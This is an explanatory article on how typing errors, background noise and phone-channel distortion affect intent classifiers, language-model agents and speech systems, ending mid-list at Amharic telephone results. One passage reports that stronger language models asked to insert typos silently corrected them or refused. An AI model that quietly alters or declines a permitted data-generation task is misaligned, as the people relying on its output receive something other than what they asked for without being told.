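# Typing errors, background noise and channel noise in dialog systems: their effects and how systems are trained to cope

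## What a dialog system takes in, and what counts as a noise shift

A dialog system is a program that people type or talk to in ordinary language to do things like book a flight, set a thermostat or query a bill. GUS, an influential early system for planning travel, dates from 1977, and its design dominated industry for over thirty years, according to *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). Developers mostly train and test dialog systems on clean input, meaning correctly spelled text or speech recorded in a quiet room. But users hit the wrong key or call from a car with the window open, and phone lines remove part of the sound. Whether a given error or distortion does any harm depends partly on the system's design.

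### One request in three designs

*On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling* (Sengupta, Krone and Mansour, 2021) uses the request "book a flight from San Jose to NYC" as its running example. In a classifier pipeline, the older design, a trained model first labels the text. One label gives the intent of the whole utterance, which is the class of request, here booking a flight. Other labels attach to single words and mark the slots, the details the request needs. Jurafsky and Martin describe the usual scheme, in which one tag marks the word that begins a slot value, another marks words that continue it, and a third marks words outside any slot. "San" therefore gets the tag that begins an origin city, "Jose" the tag that continues it, and "NYC" the tag that begins a destination. A dictionary then converts each slot value to a standard form, such as an airport code.

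One utterance rarely fills every slot, so the system keeps a dialog state, a record of everything the user has specified so far. *ESAinsTOD* (2026) writes the update as B<sub>t</sub> = DST(C<sub>t</sub>, B<sub>t−1</sub>), where the state tracker DST takes the conversation up to turn t, C<sub>t</sub>, and the previous state, B<sub>t−1</sub>, and returns the new state, B<sub>t</sub>. A policy then chooses the next step based on that state and the results of any database query. For example, it asks for the date if that is missing and makes the booking once every slot is full. Each component works on the output of the one before it, so a wrong origin city in the first step enters the state and stays there until somebody corrects it.

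Researchers score intents by accuracy and slots by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of extracted values that are right) and recall (the share of true values that the system found). In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, a system is told "Make an appointment with Chris at 10:30 in Gates 104". It extracts the right person and room but the wrong time, 11:30, so the appointment is an hour late. Precision, recall and F1 are all two thirds.

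A language-model agent replaces most of this chain with one general model. The model receives the conversation so far and a list of functions with their parameters, and it produces either words for the user or a tool call, which is a structured command with a function name and arguments. The flight request becomes something like `book_flight(origin="San Jose", destination="NYC")`. If the function also requires a date, the model should ask for it before making the call. *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (Wang, Su and Xiong, 2026) defines an action as either a pair (f, θ) of function and arguments or an explicit decision to call nothing. The function name roughly corresponds to the intent, the arguments to the slots, and the conversation history to the dialog state. Scoring is stricter than F1. *Audio2Tool* (2026) reports tool accuracy, the share of requests with the right function name, and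 exact match, which also requires every argument to agree with the reference and so gives the 11:30 appointment a score of zero.

Both designs take text. To serve callers, a developer puts a speech recognizer in front, which makes the system a cascade. According to *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), most voice agents have this form, in which a recognizer transcribes the caller, a language model works from the transcript and calls the tools, and a synthesizer speaks the reply. The language model gets only the transcript unless the developer also passes on the recognizer's confidence scores. Researchers can therefore measure the recognizer's share of the failures by replacing its output with the true wording and comparing scores, as *Audio2Tool* does in one condition.

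In principle, a speech LLM has no such joint. Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, divide the design into three parts. A speech encoder turns the waveform into a sequence of vectors or discrete units. An adapter usually shortens that sequence and maps it into the space that a text model works in. A sequence model, often a pretrained text model, then generates the output token by token. The shortening matters because three seconds of telephone audio at 8,000 samples a second make 24,000 numbers, while the flight request has eight words. Such a model can emit a tool call without an intermediate transcript, and *From Text to Voice* (2026) presents the choice between this design and a cascade as the decision that anyone deploying a voice agent has to make. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, test speech models from OpenAI, Google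 and xAI on airline, retail and telecom tasks of this kind.

In practice, the boundary between speech models and text-based systems is blurred. *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) uses a set-up in which OpenAI's speech model GPT-Live handles the conversation but passes each tool call to a separate text model. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) found the literal words of the transcript in the internal states of two openly available speech LLMs. When Billa erased the text-carrying part of those states, the models could no longer do their tasks. So a speech LLM may well make something like a recognition error in its internal states, where nobody can read it directly.

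### Clean risk and noisy risk

Machine learning normally assumes that the inputs a model receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Distribution shift is any departure from that assumption. According to *Robustness Testing of Language Understanding in Dialog Systems* (Liu, Takanobu and colleagues, 2020), it arises in dialog when developers train and evaluate a model on separate parts of the same small annotated dataset, and real users then send legitimate requests in forms that the dataset didn't contain.

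To say what kind of shift noise is, let x be the input that the user intended, y the correct answer (intent and slots, or a tool call), f the system and ℓ a loss, which in the simplest case is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The clean risk is the expected loss over the distribution D of intended inputs and answers:

$$R_{\text{clean}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

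The noise process C(x′ | x) gives the probability that the system receives x′ when the user intended x. The noisy risk averages over that process as well:

$$R_{\text{noisy}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim C(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\ell(f(x'),y)\big]$$

This definition is adapted from image recognition, where *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) measures a classifier's average performance over a set of corruptions. *Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions in Object Detectors* (2023) adds that the probability of each corruption should approximate its frequency in the real world. Suppose a system gets 4% of intact requests wrong and 14% of mistyped ones. If one request in ten contains a typing error, the noisy risk is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 14% = 5%. On a test set in which every request contains an error, it would be 14%.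 Both figures are correct, but for different choices of C. Sengupta and colleagues misspell 15% of the words in their misspelling test, and a score at that density does not estimate the error rate on ordinary traffic.

For the text model in a cascade, C covers the path from the caller's mouth to the transcript, including errors the recognizer would make even in a silent room. For a speech LLM, C covers only the path from the caller's mouth to the audio the model receives.

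Noise changes the inputs, but the answer y is the same in both formulas. Somebody who types "book a flite" wants the same booking as somebody who spells it correctly, and the mix of bookings, changes and cancellations stays the same. If an airline instead splits "change a booking" into two separate services, users' words stay the same but some of the old answers are now wrong, so the task itself has changed. Because noise does not change the answers, a developer can corrupt clean training examples and keep their labels, which is the idea behind noise injection.

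### When the right answer is out of reach

The fixed label records what the user meant, and it can be correct but of no use to the system. Wang and colleagues take the request "Set the temperature to 22" and change "22" to "32" in the transcript. They keep 22 as the correct answer because the edit represents a recognition error, not a change in what the user wants. That standard is right from the user's side, but an agent that receives only "Set the temperature to 32" has been given an ordinary request, which other users make and mean.

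A corruption is recoverable if the received input, together with whatever else the system has to go on, still singles out the right answer. "Flite" before "from San Jose" is recoverable, since hardly anything but "flight" fits. The "32" is unrecoverable from the transcript alone. Say that of 100 transcripts with "32" in them, 95 come from users who said 32 and 5 from users who said 22. The best possible system sets 32 every time and fails five users. In general, with the 0-or-1 loss, no system can bring the noisy risk below

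$$1-\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\max_y\, p(y\mid x')\big]$$

and more training does not help. It may even hurt: clean data pair "32" with 32, and corrupted copies that pair it with 22 give the model two answers to one string.

That floor depends on what the system can consult. If the user complained a minute earlier that the room was too hot, 22 becomes the better guess. The audio may help too. Billa defines the acoustic surplus of a task as I(A;Y) − I(T;Y), where I is mutual information (how much one variable reveals about another), A the audio, T the transcript and Y the answer. Since the recognizer computes the transcript from the audio, the surplus cannot be negative, and it is positive whenever a "22" that is still audible has been transcribed as "32". In principle, a speech LLM can therefore recover from an error that a cascade cannot, but it may not do so in practice. In one of Billa's examples,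 a speech LLM and a cascade with the same underlying language model both mistook "mountie" for "Amante", lost the clue that pointed to Canada, and answered New York instead of Toronto.

Liu and colleagues instead let the label change with the input. They ran written requests through a speech synthesizer and then a recognizer, which turned "leicester" into "lester", and changed the label to match the misrecognized value. When a value had changed too much to be located, they dropped it and its label. Their score therefore measures whether the understanding component interprets its transcript correctly, but it excludes the worst recognition errors and is weak evidence of whether the system identifies the destination the traveler requested.

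### Neighbors of noise

A paraphrase also leaves the answer unchanged, but the user meant to write those words. "Can you book me a flight from San Jose to NYC" is therefore a different x, which the noise process hasn't altered. Papers differ on whether to call paraphrase noise. Sengupta and colleagues include it among their seven types of noise, along with synonyms ("reserve a flight"), abbreviations ("San Jose 2 NYC"), altered word forms, capitals, punctuation and misspellings. Only misspellings are clearly mistakes, though a stuck Caps Lock key might explain some of the capitals. Liu and colleagues class paraphrase as language variety, separate from noise. The distinction is useful in practice because a spelling corrector doesn't help with paraphrases, and an average over all seven types can hide that.

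The chapter *Automatic Speech Recognition* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) treats accent, which belongs to the speaker, as a separate dimension of difficulty from channel and noise. A recognizer trained on one dialect gets words wrong for speakers of another, even in a quiet room. Ray and colleagues make the same distinction by adding noise and accents to their simulated calls separately as well as together. A text model that receives the recognizer's output cannot distinguish the two causes, since both reach it as wrong words.

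An out-of-scope request is unusual in y, the correct response. If a user asks a system that only books flights "What's the weather in San Jose?", the request may arrive without errors, and the correct response is to call nothing. A badly garbled booking request can look much the same, but the correct response is still a booking, so an agent that dismisses it as out of scope has made a mistake.

A deliberate attack involves somebody searching for the change that does most damage to a particular model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness* draws the line between average-case performance on corruptions chosen without regard to the classifier and worst-case performance on small changes tailored to it. In the notation above, the inner average becomes a maximum over some set N(x) of permitted changes:

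$$R_{\text{attack}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{x'\in N(x)}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big]$$

If all the noise falls within N(x), the worst-case risk over N(x) is at least as large as the noisy risk, and often much larger. A system that copes with ordinary typing errors may still fail on an error chosen to break it, and a poor score under attack is weak evidence of how the system performs for ordinary users.

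### Measuring recognition errors and loudness

Word error rate (WER) is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words actually spoken, after an alignment that makes the total as small as possible. For the flight request:

- Spoken: book a flight from San Jose to NYC (8 words)
- Transcribed: book flight from San Diego to NYC please
- One deletion ("a"), one substitution ("Diego") and one insertion ("please"): WER = 3/8 = 37.5%

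Insertions count in the numerator only, so WER can exceed 100%. WER also weights every word equally, even though two of the three errors above are harmless and the third sends the traveler to the wrong airport. In the Spanish calls that Popoca Moran and colleagues recorded, the two cascades had a WER of about 5 to 6% but an error rate of about 13% on amounts of money, the words that mattered most in a price negotiation.

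Signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) measures the power of the speech relative to that of the noise, in decibels (dB): SNR = 10 log₁₀(speech power / noise power). A lower SNR means more noise relative to the speech.

- Speech power 100, noise power 10: 10 log₁₀(10) = 10 dB
- Speech power 100, noise power 100: 10 log₁₀(1) = 0 dB
- Speech power 100, noise power 400: 10 log₁₀(0.25) ≈ −6 dB

Experiments use very different SNRs. Billa added babble from several talkers at 15, 10, 5 and 0 dB. Popoca Moran and colleagues set the speech 42 dB above a faint hiss, a power ratio of roughly 16,000 to 1, so loud surroundings don't explain their recognition errors. SNR does not indicate the type of noise, and it covers only added sound. A call that loses packets on the network can have an excellent SNR and still be missing the name of the city.

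## Typing errors and how they change what a text model reads

Noise in typed requests comes from slips of the finger, spelling mistakes and keyboard software. It usually produces only a wrong letter or two, but a text model works on longer units that a tokenizer cuts from the text, and one wrong letter can change several of those units.

### Where wrong letters come from

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, trace four basic typing errors to the movements that cause them. A substitution usually comes from hitting a key next to the intended one, such as u instead of i in "flught" for "flight". An insertion comes from hitting a neighboring key along with the intended one ("flkight"), and a deletion comes from missing a key ("fligt"). A transposition swaps two letters, often because the hands are mistimed.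 "Flihgt" is a likely example because touch typists type g with the left hand and h with the right.

"Flite" has a different cause, because the user hits every key as intended but spells the word by its sound. It is three edits away from "flight", more than most slips of the finger, but a reader who says it aloud recognizes the word at once.

Autocorrect produces errors that look like correct text. *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?* (Palin, Feit and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the keyboard automatically changed 8% of words among people who used autocorrect, word prediction or swipe typing. When the change is wrong, the system receives a real word that the user did not choose, such as "fight" for "flihgt". An ordinary typing slip can also produce a real word. In a sample sentence from the typo generator of *Correcting the Autocorrect* (2020), coffee cups "hate" a bold flavor, presumably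 instead of "have". Airport codes are especially vulnerable. The x key is just below s, so a request for LAX (Los Angeles) can arrive as a valid request for LAS (Las Vegas).

Other writing systems introduce additional kinds of typing errors. Japanese users type sounds that an input method converts into characters, which can produce the wrong word when several sound alike. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) tests homophones and input-method errors as well as transposed and replaced characters. Korean keyboards combine letters called jamo into syllable blocks, and a repeated or misordered keystroke can break a block apart. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such breaks account for 16.8% of the keyboard typos in a corpus of real Korean errors.

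### How often people leave errors in

The largest counts of typing errors come from typing tests. In *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018) asked 168,960 volunteers, nearly all on desktop or laptop keyboards, to copy 15 English sentences each. The average volunteer left 1.17% of characters wrong, even though about 6% of keypresses were Backspace or Delete. The slowest tenth of typists left 1.78% wrong and the fastest tenth 0.71%. In a subsample of 783 people, substitutions (1.65%) were about twice as common as omissions (0.80%) or insertions (0.67%). These three rates include errors the typists later fixed, so they add up to more than 1.17%. They don't count transpositions separately, because the standard edit count treats a swap as two errors.

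Palin and colleagues gave the same task to 37,370 phone users, who left 2.34% of characters wrong, twice the desktop rate. Phone users also pressed Backspace less often than desktop users, perhaps because fixing a mistake on a phone takes more effort. Of the errors they left, 55.6% were substitutions, 33.3% omissions and 11.1% insertions. People who relied on autocorrect typed faster than people with no assistance but left about as many errors (2.4% compared with 2.3%).

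Small rates per character become large rates per request. If each character goes wrong independently with probability p, the chance that a text of n characters contains at least one error is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each character has an independent probability p = 2% of being mistyped, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10% for a five-letter word and 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64% for a 50-character utterance. It is about 50% for the request "book a flight from San Jose to NYC", which has 34 characters including spaces.

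| Characters wrong | Five-letter word | Flight request (34 characters) | 50-letter utterance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.17% (desktop average) | 6% | 33% | 44% |
| 2% | 10% | 50% | 64% |
| 2.34% (phone average) | 11% | 55% | 69% |

The formula overestimates how many utterances contain errors when the errors cluster in some users' messages. If half of all users made no errors and the other half got 4% of characters wrong, the average would still be 2%, but only about 44% of 50-letter utterances would contain an error. The typing tests are also unrepresentative because the volunteers came to a typing website and typed as fast as they could, which probably raised the error rate. But they had the correct spelling in front of them, so the tests provide little evidence about misspellings like "flite".

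Error counts from text that people wrote for their own purposes vary widely. Vertanen and Kristensson (2019), in *Mining, Analyzing, and Modeling Text Written on Mobile Devices*, collected forum posts and identified those written on mobile devices by signatures such as "Sent from my iPhone". Their algorithm found an error in 2.03% of 1.19 million mobile sentences and in 2.62% of 11.31 million others. At the phone rate in the table, well over half of the mobile sentences should contain an error. Much of this difference is due to the algorithm, which accepts only single changes, ignores any typo that is itself an English word, and requires the correction to make the sentence more probable under a language model. The algorithm is still useful for comparing devices, which is why Vertanen and Kristensson built it. Neighboring-key substitutions appeared in 0.17% of mobile sentences and 0.08% of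 the others, and transpositions in 0.03% and 0.11%. The most common error in both groups was a missing apostrophe, which rarely changes what a request means.

Palin and colleagues cite a field study by Komninos and others that followed 12 phone users for 28 days and found about two uncorrected words in a typical session of 34 keystrokes. *Enhancing Relevance of Embedding-based Retrieval at Walmart* (2024) reports that roughly 13% of product searches contain errors. *PromptSet* (2024) estimates that about one in eight of the prompts that programmers write into their software contains a typo. That estimate extrapolates from a hand check of 200 flagged errors, of which only 33–40% were real.

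None of these counts comes from conversations with a dialog system. Walmart's searches are probably the closest match for short typed requests, and their 13% is well below the 50% that the formula gives for the flight request. A developer with access to real traffic would do better to count the errors in it than to use either number.

### Building a typo generator

Researchers who need thousands of misspelled requests usually write a program to make them. A naive one edits random letters. Zhao and colleagues' generator, MulTypo, instead imitates typing on the keyboard layout of each of 12 languages. For a text of n words and a chosen typo rate τ, it works as follows:

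1. Set the number of typos to τ × n, rounded to a whole number.
2. Exclude numbers, whether in digits or in words.
3. Draw a word with probability proportional to the square root of its length, since longer words attract more errors.
4. Draw one of the four edits and a position in the word, favoring later letters.
5. Apply the edit. A substitution uses a neighboring key, and a transposition swaps two adjacent letters only if different hands type them.
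6. If the edit is impossible, try again. If it succeeds, halve that word's weight so that typos spread across the text. Stop at the target number or after too many failed attempts.

With τ = 0.1, the eight-word flight request gets one typo. Each word's chance of receiving it is the square root of the word's length divided by the sum of these square roots, which is about 14.3. "Flight" therefore has a 17% chance and "a" has 7%. The typo damages a slot value ("San", "Jose" or "NYC") 38% of the time.

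Excluding numbers from the typos in a test avoids unrecoverable errors such as "May 6" for "May 5". But real users hit the wrong digit, so the test leaves out some of the most harmful typos. It can also still include typos that change the meaning, since a wrong letter in "LAX" can produce a different airport code. A developer can check each typo against the list of valid slot values and separately count those that turn one valid value into another.

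Zhao and colleagues tested whether MulTypo's errors look human by showing people 15 sentences from MulTypo and 15 from a naive generator that ignored the keyboard. English speakers judged an average of 10.0 of the MulTypo sentences natural, compared with 4.8 of the naive ones. Arabic was the only language in which MulTypo had no advantage. The language models they tested also performed better with MulTypo's errors than with the naive ones, possibly because the models' training text contained similar human typos. Tests that use random errors may therefore overstate how much real users' typos harm performance.

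The rate of errors matters as much as the kind of edit. Zhao and colleagues set τ to 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, which for five-letter words means errors in about 2%, 8% and 14% of letters. Only the lowest setting is close to what the typing studies measured. *Correcting the Autocorrect* describes text with 15% of its characters wrong as very hard even for a person to understand. Sengupta and colleagues built a test set with 15% of words misspelled. If each misspelling has one wrong letter, about 3% of letters are wrong, somewhat above the average for typing on phones.

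No single mix of simulated typing errors matches what all users type. The error statistics behind *Correcting the Autocorrect* contain more insertions than omissions, whereas the phone users studied by Palin and colleagues left three omissions for every insertion. Walmart's engineers added an error that MulTypo lacks, a stray space inside a word, because customers search for "air tag" when they want an "airtag".

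### Human misspellings and typos from language models

An alternative is to collect mistakes that people have made. Sengupta and colleagues took the misspellings in their test set from public lists that pair human errors with their corrections. Such lists can include phonetic errors like "flite", which a generator that makes one keyboard edit at a time cannot produce. But a list covers only the words somebody has recorded, and they point out that it transfers poorly to new languages and domains. For training data, they therefore used a generator whose error probabilities came from natural text. Their test misspellings affected slot values, raising the number of distinct values in a set of 893 airline requests from 288 to 350.

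A corpus of human errors can also be used to check a typo generator. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* found that 96.2% of 729,755 real keyboard and voice-input errors fit the five types used for its synthetic typos. This is good evidence that the types are realistic, but it does not show that the generator produces each type as often as people do.

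Language models can write typos, but stronger models are not always better at it. To build *AgentRobustBench*, a test of tool-calling agents, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's gpt-5-mini for paraphrases and most other changes to the text. They used the older gpt-4o-mini for realistic typos because stronger models tended to correct the errors silently or refuse to add them. Researchers who don't compare the output with the original could end up with a test set in which some inputs have no typos.

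The same problem affects simulated users, which are language models that play the customer in a test conversation. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) analyzes live chats between people and language models, in which people made about twice as many spelling errors as the models. A simulated user with no special instructions is therefore likely to make too few errors. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) includes a prompt for careless typing, with swapped, missing and doubled letters, phonetic shortcuts and no self-correction. Unlike MulTypo, this prompt can combine slips with casual spelling. But it specifies "frequent typos" rather than a rate, so anyone who wants 2% of characters wrong has to count the errors afterwards.

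### From wrong letters to unfamiliar pieces

A tokenizer divides text into units from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a learned vector for each one. In older word-level models, the units were whole words, and every word outside the vocabulary received the same "unknown" vector. The misspellings "flite" and "Jsoe" were therefore identical inputs. The model did not receive the letters that would let a person guess the intended word, so it could rely only on the surrounding words.

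Subword models avoid this by dividing an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces that are in the vocabulary. BERT, a text encoder from 2018 on which many intent-and-slot classifiers rest, takes the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, then repeats the process on what remains. Sengupta and colleagues list what BERT's tokenizer returns for a short word with and without a break in it:

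- "fly" → fly
- "f" and "ly" → f, ly
- "fl" and "y" → f, l, y

One training method deliberately breaks words apart, and a stray space gives the tokenizer the same strings. When a user types "fl y", the model receives three single letters instead of one familiar word.

A wrong letter has a similar effect. Suppose a vocabulary contains "flight", "fl", "ite" and all the single letters. "Flight" is one piece, while "flite" becomes fl + ite and "flihgt" becomes fl + i + h + g + t. The model learned its vectors for "fl" and "ite" largely from words like "flow" and "granite", which have nothing to do with air travel. The pieces still spell out what the user typed, but the single vector for "flight" is missing, so the model's later layers have to rebuild the meaning from the pieces. Even an invisible space at the end of a prompt can lead to poor tokenization and worse results, according to a warning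 in OpenAI's documentation that *PromptSet* cites.

### How models recover the intended word

Scrambled words show how much information survives when letters are out of order. In 2017, Sakaguchi and colleagues built a spelling corrector that represented each word by its first letter, its last letter, and an unordered collection of the letters between them. The model therefore receives identical input for "flihgt" and "flight". It also receives identical input for "form" and "from", which looks like a serious loss of information.

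Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, measured how often English words become indistinguishable when the order of their letters is ignored. They took the 1,094,782 distinct words of the British National Corpus and sorted the inner letters of each one alphabetically. Only 1,372 words, or about 0.12%, became identical to another word. When they sorted all the letters, including the first and last, 13,904 words did, or 1.27%.

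Those percentages understate the problem, because common words such as "how" and "who" are among those that collide. Multiplying the number of words by their average frequency gives about 2.5 million occurrences in the first case and 36 million in the second. The corpus has roughly 100 million words, so the first case affects 2.5% of running text and the second more than a third.

Context resolves most of these collisions. Sperduti and Moreo hid each ambiguous word in its original sentence and compared the probabilities that BERT assigned to the candidates. BERT ranked the correct word first in 96.6% of cases with inner letters sorted and in 97.0% with all letters sorted. With two candidates, guessing would be right about half the time. Because the rest of each sentence was intact, the experiment shows that English context is usually enough to identify the word, but not that BERT can read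 a sentence in which several words are scrambled. Sperduti and Moreo tested that more directly by training small BERT models from scratch on scrambled Wikipedia text, and performance dropped less than they had expected.

*Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) identifies neurons (single units in a layer) and attention heads (components that combine information from different positions in the text) that are especially active in language models when the input contains typos. The results suggest that neurons in either the early or the late layers can support typo repair from nearby text, even when the other group is inactive. Neurons in the middle layers are mainly responsible for repair that depends on wider context. The attention heads draw on the text broadly rather than concentrating on particular tokens.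 Both neurons and heads also contribute to understanding ordinary text, so typo repair seems to be part of general language processing rather than a separate module that a developer could simply strengthen.

How much the models rely on context is less clear. Sperduti and Moreo cite a 2023 study by Cao and colleagues in which GPT-4 coped well with heavily scrambled text. They also cite 2025 work by Wang and colleagues (not the Wang of *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*), which found that the form of the scrambled word mattered more than its context.

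How much context helps a dialog system recover a misspelled word probably depends on which part of the request the word belongs to. In "a flight form San Jose", the other words leave little doubt that "form" should be "from". But "a flight to" can precede any city, so the system has to recover a misspelled destination mainly from its letters.

Even a model that recovers the meaning may reproduce the misspelling in its output. Zhou and colleagues cite a reported failure in which a user typed "occrra_information" for "occera_information". The agent copied the typo into a tool name, and the software that looks up tools by name crashed because no such tool existed.

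## Background noise and channel noise in speech

A spoken request has no letters to mistype, but it passes through a room, a microphone and usually a phone or internet connection before a model receives it. Researchers simulate that path with a formula:

$$x'=\text{codec}(h*s+g\,n)$$

The term h describes how the room and the microphone alter the speech s. Noise n is added to the altered speech at a loudness set by the gain g. The codec term covers everything that happens between the microphone and the model, such as filtering, compression and lost packets.

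### Mixing speech, echo and noise

The impulse response h is what the microphone would record if someone made a sharp click where the user is standing. It contains the click followed by its reflections from the walls and furniture. The asterisk means convolution, (h * s)(t) = Σ<sub>τ</sub> h(τ) s(t − τ), which gives every instant of the speech the same trail of reflections and adds the trails together. This effect is called reverberation and is usually measured by RT60, the time the reflections take to weaken by 60 dB. In *FFASR*, Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) measured an office in which RT60 was about 0.9 seconds with bare brick walls, 0.6 with furniture and 0.3 with absorbing panels. A syllable lasts roughly a fifth of a second, so even in the furnished office the reflections of each vowel overlap the next few consonants.

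Measuring h in a real room takes time, so most researchers compute it with a simulator. Saini and colleagues tested their simulator by giving recognizers the same sentences with measured and simulated responses from that office. The two WERs differed by 1.7 points on average, which supports using simulated rooms for comparisons. However, the largest gap for any recognizer was 12.7 points, and results from one office are weak evidence about kitchens or cars.

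A noise recording can have any loudness, so g has to bring it to the chosen SNR. Let P<sub>s</sub> be the power of the speech at the microphone, h * s, and P<sub>n</sub> the power of the noise recording. Multiplying a wave by g multiplies its power by g², which gives

$$\text{SNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{P_s}{g^2P_n}\quad\Rightarrow\quad g=\sqrt{\frac{P_s}{P_n}}\;10^{-\text{SNR}/20}$$

If the two recordings have equal power, g is 10<sup>−0.25</sup> ≈ 0.56 for a target of 5 dB, 1 for 0 dB, and about 1.78 for −5 dB.

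The measured SNR depends on which samples count toward P<sub>s</sub>. Suppose the user talks for half of the recording and is silent for the rest. Averaging over the whole recording halves the measured speech power, a drop of 3 dB, so a recording mixed at 5 dB by this method has an SNR of 8 dB while the user is talking. Saini and colleagues count only the samples in which a standard detector finds speech. They also measure the SNR after simulating the room, because echoes change the relative loudness of the voice and the noise. Two papers that report results at 5 dB may therefore have tested quite different noise levels.

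Mixing also leaves out how people change their voices in noisy places. They speak louder and at a higher pitch, stretch their vowels and put more energy into the higher frequencies. This is called the Lombard effect, after the French doctor Étienne Lombard, who described it in 1911. The louder voice raises the SNR, which makes recognition easier, but it also differs from the calm reading that makes up much of the recognizer's training data. A test that adds noise to calm speech can therefore be too hard or too easy, and the mixing formula can't be used to determine which.

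### Why babble is harder than a car engine

Noises at the same SNR can differ greatly in how much they impair speech recognition. *Oído* (2026), which describes a recognizer for a five-dollar chip, mixed several kinds of noise into the same 300 recordings of people reading aloud. The table gives WER for the most accurate version of that recognizer and for the smallest English model of Whisper, a family of recognizers OpenAI has published since 2022.

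| Condition | Oído | Whisper (tiny) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | 2.5% | 5.6% |
| Car, 5 dB | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| Kitchen, 5 dB | 3.3% | 7.5% |
| Living room, 5 dB | 4.2% | 7.9% |
| Cafeteria, 5 dB | 7.2% | 12.3% |
| Four talkers, 10 dB | 8.4% | 14.5% |
| Four talkers, 5 dB | 25.9% | 35.9% |
| Echo only, RT60 0.4 s | 4.6% | 10.2% |
| Echo only, RT60 0.8 s | 12.4% | 22.5% |

Car noise at 5 dB barely raised WER, while four people talking at 5 dB multiplied Whisper's WER by six and Oído's by ten. Car noise is mostly a low rumble that changes slowly and lies below the frequencies that distinguish speech sounds. Babble, or several people talking at once, occupies the same frequencies as the user's voice and rises and falls at the pace of syllables. It also contains real words, which a recognizer is trained to transcribe, and little except loudness distinguishes them from the user's words.

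Both recognizers in the table are small, and larger ones should have lower error rates in every condition. The order of the noises is probably more general than the percentages, since it depends on the properties of the noises themselves. Larger differences in training and design also matter. *Factors affecting ASR performance* (2026), a study of recognizers for Indian languages, found that models based on Whisper handled background speech better than those based on the Conformer, another common architecture.

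Even "babble" is too broad a label for comparing results. *Read My Lips* (2026) found that restaurant noise had to be 0.8 to 1 dB louder, relative to the speech, than a mixture of six talkers to produce the same word error rate in Whisper.

### From the microphone to the phone network

Speech can become distorted at the device, before it reaches any network. Covering the microphone or turning away from it weakens the high frequencies and muffles the voice. Clipping happens when the voice is louder than the microphone can register. It flattens the peaks of the wave, which adds frequencies that weren't in the voice.

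A traditional phone line carries only frequencies from about 300 to 3,400 Hz. Vowels survive this well, but according to Saini and colleagues, most of the energy of consonants is between 2,000 and 8,000 Hz, and the line removes about three quarters of that range. The difference between "s" and "f" is largely in the missing part, which is why people spelling a name over the phone say "S as in Sam". An agent that takes down names or booking codes depends on such differences.

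The network samples this band 8,000 times a second, which can represent frequencies only up to half that rate, or 4,000 Hz. Most recognizers are built for 16,000 samples a second, so software fills in a value between each pair of samples, but this doesn't restore the missing frequencies. In *Factors affecting ASR performance*, neural tools that generate a plausible upper band made the audio more pleasant for people but raised the word error rate.

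G.711, the codec of the traditional phone network, stores each sample in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. Evenly spaced levels would be too coarse for quiet sounds, so G.711 uses companding: it stretches the quiet part of the range, squeezes the loud part, and reverses the mapping at the other end. In the μ-law version, a sample x between −1 and 1 becomes

$$F(x)=\text{sgn}(x)\,\frac{\ln(1+255|x|)}{\ln 256}$$

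A sample at 1% of full loudness maps to about 0.23, which puts some 29 levels between it and silence, compared with one level with even spacing. *Factors affecting ASR performance* gives an idea of what would happen without this mapping. Recognizers were stable with audio at 10 to 12 bits per sample but got much worse at 8 bits and below, presumably with evenly spaced levels.

G.711 uses 64,000 bits a second, while the original codec of GSM, the second-generation (2G) mobile standard, uses 13,000. GSM reduces the bit rate partly by sending the settings of a simple model of the human voice, so sounds that don't fit the model, such as other people talking in the background, come out distorted. The Indian-language study found that GSM consistently made recognition worse. Newer codecs lose less of the sound. AMR wideband, common on later mobile networks, carries frequencies up to about 7,000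 Hz, and Opus, the usual codec for calls in a web browser, can carry the full frequency range that matters for speech.

People and recognizers don't always rank codecs in the same order. *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) compared AMR wideband with the codec of P.25 Phase 2, a radio standard for emergency services, while corrupting bits in bursts of different lengths. Human listeners and Google's recognizer did better with AMR wideband at every burst length. Whisper did better with P.25 when the bursts were one or two bits long, and with AMR wideband when they were four bits or longer. A developer who picks a codec by how clear it sounds may therefore pick the wrong one for the recognizer.

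The best recent measurements of a whole phone channel come from Amharic, a major language of Ethiopia. Marilign, Molero and colleagues (2026), in *TeleASR-Amharic*, first studied customer calls to Ethio Telecom. They couldn't publish those calls for privacy reasons, so they had eight people record scripted calls in a studio and then degraded the recordings to resemble the network. Ethio-ASR-Amharic, the recognizer with the lowest average WER, got these results:

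- Studio recording: 40.6%
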